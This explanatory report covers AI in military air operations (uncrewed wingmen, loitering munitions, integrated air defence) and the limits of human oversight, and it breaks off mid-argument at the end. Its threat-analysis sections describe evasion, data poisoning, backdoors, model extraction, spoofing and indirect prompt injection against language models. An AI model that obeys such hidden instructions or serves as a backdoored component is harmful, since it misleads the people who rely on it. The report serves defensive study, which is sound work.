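# AI vulnerabilities and human oversight in air operations: manned-unmanned teaming, loitering munitions and air defence

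## The three kinds of system and the place of AI and people in them

Air forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in three main kinds of weapon system. An uncrewed wingman is a combat drone built to fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots, an arrangement called manned-unmanned teaming. A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then destroys itself in striking it. An integrated air defence system links radars, command posts and weapons so that they share one picture of the sky. In all three, software does work that aircrew or radar operators used to do, while a person keeps some authority over the use of force. Engineers, officers and lawyers disagree about how useful that authority is when the software makes a mistake or an enemy misleads it.

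The systems all follow the kill chain, the military name for the steps from noticing a target to judging whether a strike worked. The usual American list, given in The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means picking up a sign that something is there. Fixing means establishing where and what it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means deciding whether to attack and with which weapon. Engaging is the attack itself, and assessing is checking whether it worked.

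### Origins

American crews were steering explosive-laden bombers by radio from accompanying aircraft in 1944, although *Manned–Unmanned Teaming* (Ranjan, 2025) calls the D-21 drone of the 1960s the first attempt to use drones together with a crewed aircraft. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States wanted another way to photograph defended territory, and in 1962 it ordered a version of its A-12 reconnaissance aircraft that could carry and launch the D-21. Once released, the drone flew a preset route without direction from the crew that had launched it. The US Army came closer to the present meaning of manned-unmanned teaming in March 2015, when it formed a squadron that paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones. A NATO standard grades such pairings from level 1, receiving the drone's sensor data second-hand, to level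 5, controlling the whole flight including launch and recovery. The Apache squadron could work at levels 2 to 4. Because the scale measures how much of the drone a person controls, it is poorly suited to a drone that steers itself and takes orders about what to achieve. The US Air Force pursued that kind of drone in a research programme called Skyborg and then in its plans for a new fighter, which by 2022 had grown into a "family of systems" that included cheaper uncrewed aircraft (Brown, 2025, *Ready, Fire, Aim*).

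Loitering munitions began in the 1980s as weapons against air defences. A radar crew can defeat an incoming missile by switching the radar off, but a drone that circles for hours can wait for it to come back on. Accounts differ on who had the idea first. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, which reads like the manufacturer's own version, credits Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the maker of the radar-hunting Harpy. The National Interest's *Why Loitering Munitions Are the Newest and Deadliest Threat* traces Harpy to the 1982 Lebanon War, when Israel used decoy drones to tempt Syrian crews into switching on their radars and then fired missiles at them. Harpy combined the drone and the missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points to an earlier project, AXILLARY, which never produced a working weapon but probably influenced Harpy. Force India's *Unmanned and Intelligent* names an American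 forerunner, the anti-ship missile TASM, which searched for Soviet ships and attacked any it found. The important step for AI came later, when IAI replaced Harpy's radio receiver with a camera and called the result Harop. Harpy could find a radar by its signal, but a person or a model has to interpret Harop's video to identify a target.

### Programmes in late 2026

The United States has the largest wingman programme on public record. Its Air Force calls the aircraft collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). In 2023 it was planning for about 1,000 of them, two for each of some 500 advanced crewed fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for two types, General Atomics's FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (the prototypes' designations begin with a Y). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force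 advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The Air Force buys the mission software separately. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) already have funded orders. The Air Force is due to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

Testing continues alongside production. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports a test, made public in July 2026, in which a YFQ-44A fired a live missile at a simulated target. By September the FQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters, though they were not yet controlling it (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In early October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in the air (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat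 Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*), and in November several CCAs flew in formation for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The production order therefore preceded the first flight in which a fighter pilot directed one of these aircraft, although an F-22 had earlier controlled a stand-in drone. This overlap is deliberate, as the U.S. Air Force's 2026 briefing slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, state: "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected". Nine more companies hold early contracts for a second batch of designs, and Lockheed Martin plans to fly its own wingman, Vectis, in 2027, according to *Lockheed Martin Expands Vectis Production With Four Additional Aircraft* (D'Urso, 2026).

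In December 2025 Australia's air force used a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a fighter-sized target drone with an air-to-air missile, a step it took before the United States. European programmes are less advanced. The Netherlands agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs with the US Air Force, according to Air Combat Command's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The German company Helsing unveiled its own design, the CA-1 Europa, in 2025, with a first flight planned for 2027. Turkey's jet-powered Kızılelma, built by Baykar, first flew in December 2022 and shot down a target drone in November 2025.

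Public information on China and Russia is scarcer and older. Ranjan lists China's FH-97 and GJ-11 drones as wingmen, with the two-seat version of the J-20 fighter as their likely controller, but warns that information is limited. Russia flew its S-70 Okhotnik drone with an Su-57 fighter in 2019 and reportedly used the drone against Ukraine in June 2023. It also exhibited a smaller wingman, Grom, in 2020. Neither country announces test milestones as the US Air Force does, so it is uncertain what stage their programmes have reached in late 2026. Loitering munitions, by contrast, are past the prototype stage. Harop, the American Switchblade, Turkey's Kargu and Russia's Lancet are all in service, and the Lancet has been used in Syria and Ukraine, according to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*.

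### Fixed rules and trained models

A fixed rule is an instruction that an engineer wrote down. For example, an air defence computer might have a rule that labels an aircraft a threat if it gives no coded reply to a radio query, flies faster than a set speed and heads for the defended base. Anyone with access to the code can read the rule, work out what it will do in a given case and change it.

To build a trained model, by contrast, engineers choose a mathematical function *f* with a very large set of adjustable numbers, θ, and collect *n* examples, such as images *x*, each with its correct label *y*. A training procedure then adjusts θ to make the average error small by minimising (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ*), where *L* is a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. Nobody writes down what a missile launcher looks like. The criterion for recognising one is spread across millions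 of numbers, and it can include incidental features of the examples, such as the desert behind most of the launchers in the photographs.

The characteristic weakness follows from the formula. Training reduces the error on the examples supplied and, if they are a fair sample, on new inputs that resemble them. It sets no limit on the error in other conditions, such as snow, a different camera or an aircraft type that entered service after the engineers collected the data. The output may also give no warning of an error. A typical classifier with the labels tank, truck and bus divides 100 per cent of its confidence among them, so it must label a tractor as one of the three, sometimes with a high score.

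Rules also fail in cases their writers did not foresee, but an investigator can usually find the faulty line. Engineers have only partial tools for inspecting learned models, and nobody can certify a large one by reading it. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, go a little too far when they call today's learning algorithms a black box that cannot explain or guarantee certain behaviours.

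In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. It attempts a task many times, usually in simulation, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The simulator then takes the place of the training data, so the program is not trained on anything the simulator leaves out. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) describes American test pilots flying against simulated opponents with software that ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning. The term "AI pilot" can therefore refer to different kinds of software.

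How much a system does alone also does not depend on whether its software is rule-based or trained. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automation, which depends on external control, from autonomy, which operates without human intervention. Harpy can attack a radar on its own without a trained model, whereas a trained model might do no more than draw boxes on a screen for an operator.

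### A fighter pilot directing a wingman

In one kind of mission the US Air Force is rehearsing, an F-22 pilot and one wingman have to clear an area of enemy fighters. People plan the flight, set its limits and launch the drone. Two layers of software then fly it. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and safe, while mission autonomy, the layer above, supplies the tactics a pilot otherwise would. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a standard interface between the layers lets the service change one without rewriting the other, and Anduril once switched mission software mid-flight.

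At a February 2026 panel, published as the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), officers described a set-up in which an F-22 pilot gives a drone orders instead of steering it. The pilot taps the orders into a tablet, a data link carries them to the mission software, and the software reports back what it is doing. The officers compared the orders to "plays" in a team sport. An early, simple one, quoted in TWZ's *Coders in fighter squadrons likely coming as drone revolution looms*, is "fly formation off me".

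**Find, fix and track.** Sensors on the drone, the fighter or a distant aircraft pick up a contact. Conventional signal processing, which uses fixed mathematics, turns the echoes into a track, which is a moving point with a position, speed and heading. The computer predicts the point's next position, compares the prediction with the next measurement and corrects the track. Trained models can help identify the type of aircraft.

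In targeting, the software may flag threats and recommend an attack, but operators confirm that the contact is hostile and authorise the weapon, according to officers quoted in Aerospace America. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* describes how, years earlier, an Air Force general imagined this exchange as a verdict of "live" or "die" for each contact on the screen.

**Engage.** At this stage the work returns to the machine. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement a general says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true, because the operator consents before the sequence begins. The operator's control then depends largely on how narrow the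 parameters are and how much can change before the missile leaves. In the live-fire test, Anduril's software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft, and the aircraft fired at a target beyond the line of sight. An operator in that position judges a symbol that other sensors and software have put on a display.

**Assess.** The drone's sensors show whether the contact has gone, and people draw the conclusion. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the aircraft, told the panel he would like a large language model to explain after landing why the software acted as it did, much as pilots debrief one another. But the model could give a fluent but wrong explanation, so someone would still have to check it against the recorded data.

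### A loitering munition searching an area

Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes loitering munitions as a class of autonomous missile that stays in the air and selects a target before striking. The stage at which a human decides depends mostly on the sensor.

Before launching a radar-hunting munition such as Harpy, people choose the area and the kind of radar to attack. The munition then flies a search pattern to detect radar signals. Its onboard computer uses fixed rules to compare each signal with stored descriptions of enemy radars, and if one matches, the weapon homes in on the source. It finds, fixes, tracks, targets and engages the radar without further human action. Assessment is the weak step because the weapon destroys itself in the attack, and a radar that has gone silent may be wrecked or just switched off.

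A camera-guided munition usually sends video to an operator, who searches for the target, selects it and approves the attack. Trained models can assist with two parts of this process. One model scans the video and marks objects that resemble vehicles or launchers, which speeds up the search but also steers the operator's attention towards whatever it has marked. Another handles terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the flight. It keeps the selected object in the centre of the frame even if the radio link fails, when the operator may no longer be able to call off the attack. If the designers also let a trained model search for and select a target after the link fails, the last human decision is the launch, as with Harpy. Identifying the target is much harder than it is for Harpy, though, because a bus and a rocket launcher can look alike from above, whereas few civilian objects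 transmit like a missile radar.

### A command post sorting radar tracks

An air defence crew faces a sky full of objects, most of them friendly or civilian. Hayhurst and colleagues note that automation has long helped air defence systems detect, track, prioritise and select incoming threats, and sometimes engage them.

Air defence radars scan the sky, and computers join the echoes into tracks using the same predict-and-correct mathematics as a fighter. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment then sends each aircraft a radio query that calls for a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one proves little, because the equipment may be broken or switched off, or the aircraft may be a civilian one without military codes. Identification therefore also depends on rules about speed, height, heading and whether the track keeps to an agreed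 corridor. Trained models are most useful where such rules work poorly, for example in telling a small drone from a bird. The computer then ranks the threats, largely by how soon each could reach something worth defending, and proposes a weapon.

In one mode, the crew approves each launch at the targeting step. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless someone stops it. The short time available gives crews a reason to use automatic mode. An aircraft first seen 60 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres a second arrives in four minutes. A missile closing at 1,000 metres a second from the same distance arrives in one, and the interceptor needs part of that minute to fly out. After launch, computers guide the interceptor while the crew watches the track to see whether it breaks up and decides whether to fire again.

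Uncrewed aircraft also complicate air defence for their own side. A returning wingman is another fast-moving track heading towards a friendly base, with no pilot aboard to answer a radio call. Jensen told the panel that everyone flying near the drones, not only the pilot directing them, must be able to trust them to stay in their assigned airspace.

### In the loop, on the loop, and how far to trust

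A human in the loop must approve each engagement before it happens, so the weapon does not fire if the person does nothing. A human on the loop watches and can stop an engagement, but the weapon fires if the person does not step in.

Officials use the terms loosely. In the DefenseScoop article, Maj. Gen. R. Scott Jobe promises "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future", but the same article describes a procedure in which a person consents to every weapon release, which is ordinarily defined as in the loop. Hayhurst and colleagues class the American Patriot air defence system as human-in-the-loop, but they attribute several of its fratricides, mistaken attacks on its own side, to excessive trust that made Patriot a fully autonomous weapon in practice. A formal power of approval therefore does not determine how much a person contributes. More than one person may also be involved, as Jensen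 expects dozens of people to deal with a single wingman in a day.

The arrangement can fail through automation bias, where operators rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, or through algorithm aversion, where they reject the output even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. Identifying either error requires data on accuracy as well as on the operator's behaviour. Suppose a crew identifies aircraft correctly 80 per cent of the time unaided and the computer does so 90 per cent of the time. A crew that overrules the computer whenever they disagree is showing algorithm aversion. If enemy interference then cuts the computer's accuracy to 60 per cent and the crew, unaware of this, follows every recommendation, it is showing automation bias, even though the same deference would have been sensible before the interference.

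Pilots can find it hard to tell whether their trust in a drone is well founded. At the February panel, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the acquisition of the wingmen, recalled that pilots new to the control display wanted every piece of information about the drone. After watching it perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less and gave it broader orders. Helfrich took this as a sign of growing trust, which may have been well founded, since a pilot who checks everything has no attention left for flying. But the pilots gained their confidence in simulation, so it is a good guide to combat only as far as combat resembles the simulated conditions, and the same limit applies to a trained model.

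### Malfunction, attack and bad orders

Suppose a loitering munition sent to find a rocket launcher hits a bus. This may be an ordinary malfunction, in which the model misidentified the bus because its training images included few buses seen from above at dusk. Better data or tighter limits on use would make a repeat less likely. An enemy may instead have caused the mistake by changing what the camera saw, feeding the weapon a false position or corrupting its training data. Repairing that one flaw would then help less, because the enemy will look for another. Or the munition may have worked as its designers intended, after an operator drew the search area across a road full of refugees and set it to strike any large vehicle. In that case, better recognition would only have made the munition carry out the bad order more reliably.

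If a model errs by accident in one flight out of a hundred, testers can estimate that rate, and the errors will tend to be scattered across flights. An enemy who knows what causes the error can choose when to trigger it, and can do so in every aircraft that carries the same software. A one per cent failure rate in testing therefore does not limit the failure rate under attack.

Real cases can mix all of these. A commander who sends a munition into terrain its model was never trained for has given a bad order, but the result looks like a malfunction, and an enemy who notices the malfunction can start to provoke it deliberately. Investigators need the orders, the software version and the sensor recordings to tell the causes apart, but a loitering munition destroys any recordings it has not already transmitted.

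## Threat analysis: where an attack can enter each system

An analyst studying how an enemy might steer a munition onto the bus starts with a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they know about the system, which parts they can reach and what they want to happen. These answers rule out many kinds of attack. A militia that owns a rocket launcher can repaint it or cover it with netting, but has probably never seen the munition's software. A foreign intelligence service may have stolen a copy of the model. An employee of the manufacturer can alter the training data without breaking in.

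The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal. In an integrity violation, the system gives a wrong answer that suits the attacker, as when an air defence computer labels an incoming bomber friendly. In an availability breakdown, the system fails to answer in time, for example because the attacker feeds the model inputs that take unusually long to process. If a missile is a minute away, a ten-second delay uses up a good part of the time left to intercept it. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data, such as which kinds of track the model ranks as harmless.

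A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need no inside information, and report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is realistic against a commercial service that classifies any image it receives, but much less so against a weapon, because an attacker cannot submit a thousand images to an uncrewed wingman in flight and see how it labels them. The attacker could instead recover an unexploded munition and study its hardware, or train a substitute model on similar images and use it to develop an attack that might also work on the real one.

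The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI as part of its SABER programme. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive different amounts of information about the system under test so that DARPA can see how much the level of access matters.

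### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and extraction

An evasion attack changes what the model senses without changing the model itself. Training holds the example images *x* fixed and adjusts the model's parameters θ until the error is small. An attacker who knows θ can instead keep it fixed and search for the smallest change δ to an image that makes the model's output *f*(*x* + δ; θ) equal *t*, the wrong label the attacker wants. In a digital image, δ can be too faint for a person to see. A pattern on a real vehicle has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so it is usually visible, though an onlooker may take it for dirt or decoration.

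Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose engineers have 99,800 sound images and an attacker adds 200 bad ones. Training minimises the average error over all 100,000, so a model that reproduces the attacker's 200 labels scores slightly better than one that ignores them. Engineers usually notice poisoning meant to spoil the whole model, because its accuracy drops. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answers for only a few chosen inputs and leaves its average accuracy almost unchanged.

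A backdoor is a hidden flaw that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch and behaved normally otherwise. Later experimenters used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data must be able to alter the training set and later put the trigger in front of the sensor.

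In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs a model from its outputs. The attacker cannot make an exact copy, according to the research that Vassilev and colleagues review, but a copy that performs about as well may be enough. Extraction is often preparation for another attack, because an attacker with a good copy can use it to design an evasion attack in private.

Poisoning and evasion are easy to confuse. In a well-known experiment, stickers made a vision model read a stop sign as a speed limit. The experimenters had not tampered with the model's training, and Vassilev and colleagues class the experiment as evasion. However, Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents it as an example of how a trivial trigger can activate latent poisoning. The distinction matters for defence because an air force would still be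 vulnerable to this kind of attack even if it protected its training data perfectly.

### Training data and purchased models

To build a recogniser for a munition, engineers collect images, clean them, have them labelled, train the model and test it. Hershkovitz regards collection as the most exposed stage, because developers who are short of data take it from public datasets and the internet. Cleaning can remove irregularities that would have revealed tampering. The people who label the images may be insiders with a grudge or anonymous crowdsourced workers. A model whose fault appears only when the attacker's trigger is present will then pass a final test on clean images.

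Military images pose a further difficulty because the enemy owns many of the objects in them. An enemy government decides where its launchers stand and what they look like whenever a satellite passes over. This resembles what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, where the attacker controls the examples and someone else labels them in good faith.

Bad images or labels do their damage at the fix step. Tracking and engagement can then work perfectly on the wrong object. For a wingman trained in simulation, the equivalent would be a false figure in the simulator, such as the range of an enemy missile, and the error would come out in how the aircraft engages. (Researchers have also attacked learned flight controllers directly.)

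Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious than Hershkovitz about how easily anyone could poison a model, because the attacker needs some control over training. Their real-world examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, whose developers all kept updating the model with material that outsiders had sent in. A munition whose model is not updated after delivery does not have this weakness, but an air defence model that engineers retrain every month on recent radar tracks does, because the enemy produces some of those tracks.

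Many developers also fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means adjusting it with their own data. Researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning. Hershkovitz calls this a one-to-many risk, because a single poisoned model can end up in thousands of systems. Hershkovitz writes that defence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, but does not name a weapon that contains one.

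The same concern applies to commercial mission software. Shield AI's Hivemind was the software behind November's formation flight and also took the wingmen through long-range air combat tactics, Stassis reported. A flaw in such software could affect almost any step of the kill chain in every aircraft that carried it. Buying from several companies limits the spread, but less than it appears to if they all built on the same open-source libraries.

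### Sensors and satellite navigation

An attack through the sensors happens during the mission and requires no access to the system's internals. A pattern or decoy can cause a camera-guided munition to mislabel an object at the fix step. It can also disrupt tracking, so that the munition loses the launcher or switches to the truck beside it. Only experiments can show how often such attacks succeed with real cameras outdoors.

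Much of the danger to radar predates AI, since jamming and decoys work on conventional signal processing. Shaza Arif, in an opinion piece for The Forge, an Australian defence website, reasonably warns that evasion attacks can impair radars and that attacks on military AI could lead to fratricide. However, evasion in NIST's sense is possible only where a trained model interprets the radar's output. An even simpler trick works on Harpy. Because it relies on a fixed library of radar signals, a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar can deceive it. If an enemy aircraft could give a valid coded reply to an IFF query, the defenders would probably identify it as friendly whether a rule or a model made the decision.

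Carrying several kinds of sensor helps a system resist attack if the sensors fail independently. Paint that confuses a colour camera, for example, may have no effect on a thermal one. Arif recommends independent channels for this reason. When a prospective contractor asked whether defeating a single sensor would count in SABER, DARPA answered that the red team would need to consider effects on several. Vassilev and colleagues cite some studies in which models that combine images with other inputs resisted attack better, but also others in which attackers fooled such models by manipulating all the inputs at once.

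Satellite navigation is vulnerable because the signals are faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them out, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. A spoofed munition might compute that it is over its assigned search area when it is three kilometres to the south. Its recognition model could then work correctly and still pick out a launcher-shaped vehicle in a place its commander had excluded. So the attack corrupts the find step, by moving the search, and the fix step, by giving the wrong position for anything the munition detects.

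A wingman with a false position may also leave the corridor that its own side's air defences expect it to use. The nearest battery then detects an unidentified aircraft heading for the base. The attack on the wingman has in effect become an attack on the air defences as well, even though the battery's equipment is working correctly.

### Radio links and software updates

Jamming the link between a munition and its operator affects the engage step because the operator can no longer call off the strike. Jamming in Ukraine has given designers a strong reason to fit terminal guidance, but an enemy who jams the link to a munition with such guidance then has only to deceive the model. According to DARPA, Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, thinks researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine different methods to cause real harm on the battlefield.

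Sending false orders is harder than jamming, provided the link uses sound encryption and the keys are safe. An enemy who managed it could redirect a wingman at the targeting step or send it home. Listening is easier, and even when the enemy cannot read the messages, the pattern of transmissions can show which aircraft is giving orders and roughly when an attack is coming.

Software updates can change any step of the kill chain and quickly reach a whole fleet. The usual protection is a cryptographic signature, which lets the aircraft check that a file comes from the right source and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. This check does not detect changes an intruder made before the manufacturer signed the software. Air forces also have reason to update quickly, since an enemy's tactics change from week to week. The standard interface that let Anduril switch mission software in mid-flight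 helps them do so, but faster updates leave less time to examine the software.

An intruder might get close to such software by ordinary means. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported break-in at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. According to one source, the intruders exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of the platform that manages the rest. Contractors reportedly discovered this while patching a flaw. The Pentagon has not officially confirmed the attack, and Cloud One handles personnel, pay, logistics and maintenance, so there is no sign that anyone reached weapon software. Still, without attacking any AI, an intruder could alter maintenance records and ground aircraft that are fit to fly.

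### Messages between machines and the operator's display

Wingmen and air defence posts exchange tracks so that one can act on what another has seen. A standard way for the receiving computer to combine these reports is to weight each one by its stated precision. Suppose a fighter's own radar puts a contact at 40 kilometres, give or take 0.2, and a message from a wingman puts it at 43 kilometres, give or take 0.05. The weights are 1/0.2² = 25 and 1/0.05² = 400, so the combined estimate is (25 × 40 + 400 × 43)/425, or about 42.8 kilometres. The message has largely overridden the radar, which is sensible if the wingman has the better view but dangerous if the message is false. Engineers therefore add checks that reject reports too far from the expected value. A false message that passed these checks would corrupt the track step for everyone who received it.

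*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) models threats to a simulated team of ground vehicles with cameras, an AI agent that classifies their images, a human analyst and a command centre. An attacker can inject false data through the vehicles' radio links, plant a backdoor in the agent during training, or deceive or bribe the analyst. The vehicles check one another by converging on a suspected target and photographing it from several angles. The command centre also mixes in bait tasks with known answers, and repairs or replaces any team member that gets too many wrong.

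With these defences, the team completed about 80 per cent of its missions under frequent attack, eight times the rate of an undefended team, according to the paper's summary, though its introduction gives 60 per cent. The gain depends on attack rates that the researchers chose. The method would be harder to apply to aircraft. Ground vehicles can stop to take a second look, but a wingman closing on an enemy fighter may not have time, and neighbouring aircraft may be relying on the same track.

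The operator's display comes at the end of the chain. An attacker who reached it could change a symbol from unknown to hostile, hide a contact, or bury an important one among false alarms. This would corrupt targeting, and also assessment if the display showed an intact target as destroyed. But an attacker rarely needs to reach the display, because a false label from a poisoned model or a spoofed sensor looks the same there as a true one.

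The simulation by Wan and colleagues illustrates how an attack can bypass the human analyst. The AI agent calculates its own uncertainty *u*, between 0 and 1, and consults the analyst only when *u* is above a threshold. The final probability of each label is *b* + *a*·*u*, where *b* is the agent's belief in that label and *a* is the analyst's estimate. If *u* is 0.4, the analyst supplies 40 per cent of the answer. If an attack makes the agent confidently wrong and *u* falls to 0.02, the analyst's share would be 2 per cent, and in practice the agent would not consult the analyst.

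Some attacks target the operator's trust instead. Hershkovitz points out that the mere suspicion of poisoning can lead commanders to slow down, overrule their systems or abandon them. If the systems are sound, this reaction is algorithm aversion, and an enemy might be able to cause it with a well-placed rumour, which takes far less effort than a real attack.

### Instructions hidden in text

A command post may use a language model to summarise reports or suggest plans. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on in the same stream of text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in a document the model will later read, such as a captured file, a public web page or an intercepted message. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it does not require the attacker to log in to the system.

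Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which hidden text made a model summarise its sources wrongly, suppress some of them, waste time on a pointless task or leak private data. Where the tool searches a store of documents, researchers have achieved several of these effects by planting a single document. In the kill chain, such attacks are most likely to affect targeting, where the tool could leave a hospital out of its summary of an area, and assessment, where it could wrongly report that a strike succeeded.

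The software that keeps a wingman stable does not read documents, so hidden text cannot affect it directly. The danger depends on what the tool that does read them is allowed to do. If it only drafts a summary, an officer who checks the originals can catch the error, but if it can pass orders to aircraft, it may turn the hidden text into an order. Existing defences do not stop every attack, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and restrict what the model can do.

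### The three systems compared

Their different uses of software and people make the systems vulnerable in different places.

| System | Entry points that matter most | How far an error spreads | Could a person notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed wingman | Messages between aircraft, radio links, purchased mission software and its updates | Through shared tracks to the formation, and through shared software to the fleet | Often, if the pilot's own sensors also see the contact. Seldom, if the target is beyond sight and appears only as a symbol |
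| Loitering munition | Camera or radar receiver, satellite navigation, the operator's link, training data | Usually one strike, though every munition with the same model has the same flaw | Only while the video link works and someone is watching. After launch, nobody can for a radar-hunter like Harpy |
| Integrated air defence system | Radar and IFF, messages between posts, the operator's display, models retrained on recent tracks | To every post and battery that shares the air picture, and to friendly aircraft in range | Within minutes at best. In automatic mode, only if someone already has doubts |

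Air defence has the most people watching it, but a single false track can still do the most damage there because so many of those people are looking at the same air picture. The damage from one deceived loitering munition is limited to a wasted warhead or the deaths of people in one wrong place, but there may be no one in a position to see it happen.

### Weaknesses that AI adds

One way to tell whether AI is responsible for a weakness is to ask whether the attack would still work if fixed rules replaced the trained model. Jamming, false satellite positions, stolen passwords and tampered updates would still work. Any networked weapon has these problems, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computers to the ordinary literature on cybersecurity. Poisoned training data, backdoors learned from it and instructions hidden in text would fail, because there would be no training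 to corrupt and no language model to manipulate. Some evasion attacks also work without AI. A plywood decoy launcher can fool a rule, a model or a person, but only trained models are vulnerable to a faint pattern that changes an image's label without visibly changing the image.

Poisoning has two advantages over altering a weapon's code, although an intruder with access to the manufacturer's training data could often alter the code too and get a more predictable result. First, if the manufacturer takes data or models from public sources, the attacker can corrupt them without entering a protected network. Second, a backdoor can be harder to find than malicious code. Research that Vassilev and colleagues cite found that a backdoor looks the same as a natural feature of the data unless the inspector makes assumptions about the attack.

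Repairing a model is also harder than correcting a rule. The best-tested remedy for evasion is to train the model on attacked examples with their correct labels, which takes a lot of extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. An air force that protects its munitions this way may have to accept more mistakes in ordinary use.

AI also removes some weaknesses. Terminal guidance makes a munition harder to stop by jamming, but makes it vulnerable to an enemy that can deceive its cameras. Whether the trade is wise depends on how good the enemy is at each kind of attack.

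### From possible attacks to likely ones

A threat model can show that a route into a system exists, but not how often anyone will use it or how much work that would take. A backdoor, for example, has to enter the training data, survive data cleaning, survive retraining, be triggered in the field and get past the operator. If each of those five steps had a 50 per cent chance of success and they were independent, the attack would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Nobody has published real figures for a fielded weapon. A patient state could also try many times.

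The public record does little to fill the gap. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and cites four main cases, which concern a chatbot; Wikipedia and a collection of web images; a Russian-linked propaganda network; and a model for prescribing a blood thinner. Two of the four were researchers' demonstrations, and none involved a weapon. DARPA is more cautious. In its description of SABER, it writes that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. It adds that most tests took place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. SABER is meant to address this lack of knowledge, but AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, reported that it would last only about two years, including the time needed to build the red team and its tools.

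Evidence from civilian systems suggests that real attackers prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. An army that wants to hide a launcher may likewise try netting and smoke well before it tries attacks that require machine-learning expertise.

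The lack of confirmed attacks on military AI is weak evidence that none has occurred. Governments have reasons to keep quiet about a successful attack, whether they carried it out or suffered it, and victims may not know they were attacked. Hershkovitz notes that the failures of a poisoned forecasting or maintenance model can be mistaken for natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that may occur in any model as conditions change.

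## Theory: why human approval can fail together with the machine

An air force that cannot tell whether an enemy has tampered with its software may still count on the person who approves each attack to catch the mistakes. A short argument gives reason to doubt this:

1. Approval prevents a wrong attack only if the person can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.
2. The person often sees the target only through the system that made the recommendation.
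3. So a fault or an attack that misleads the system can mislead the person as well.

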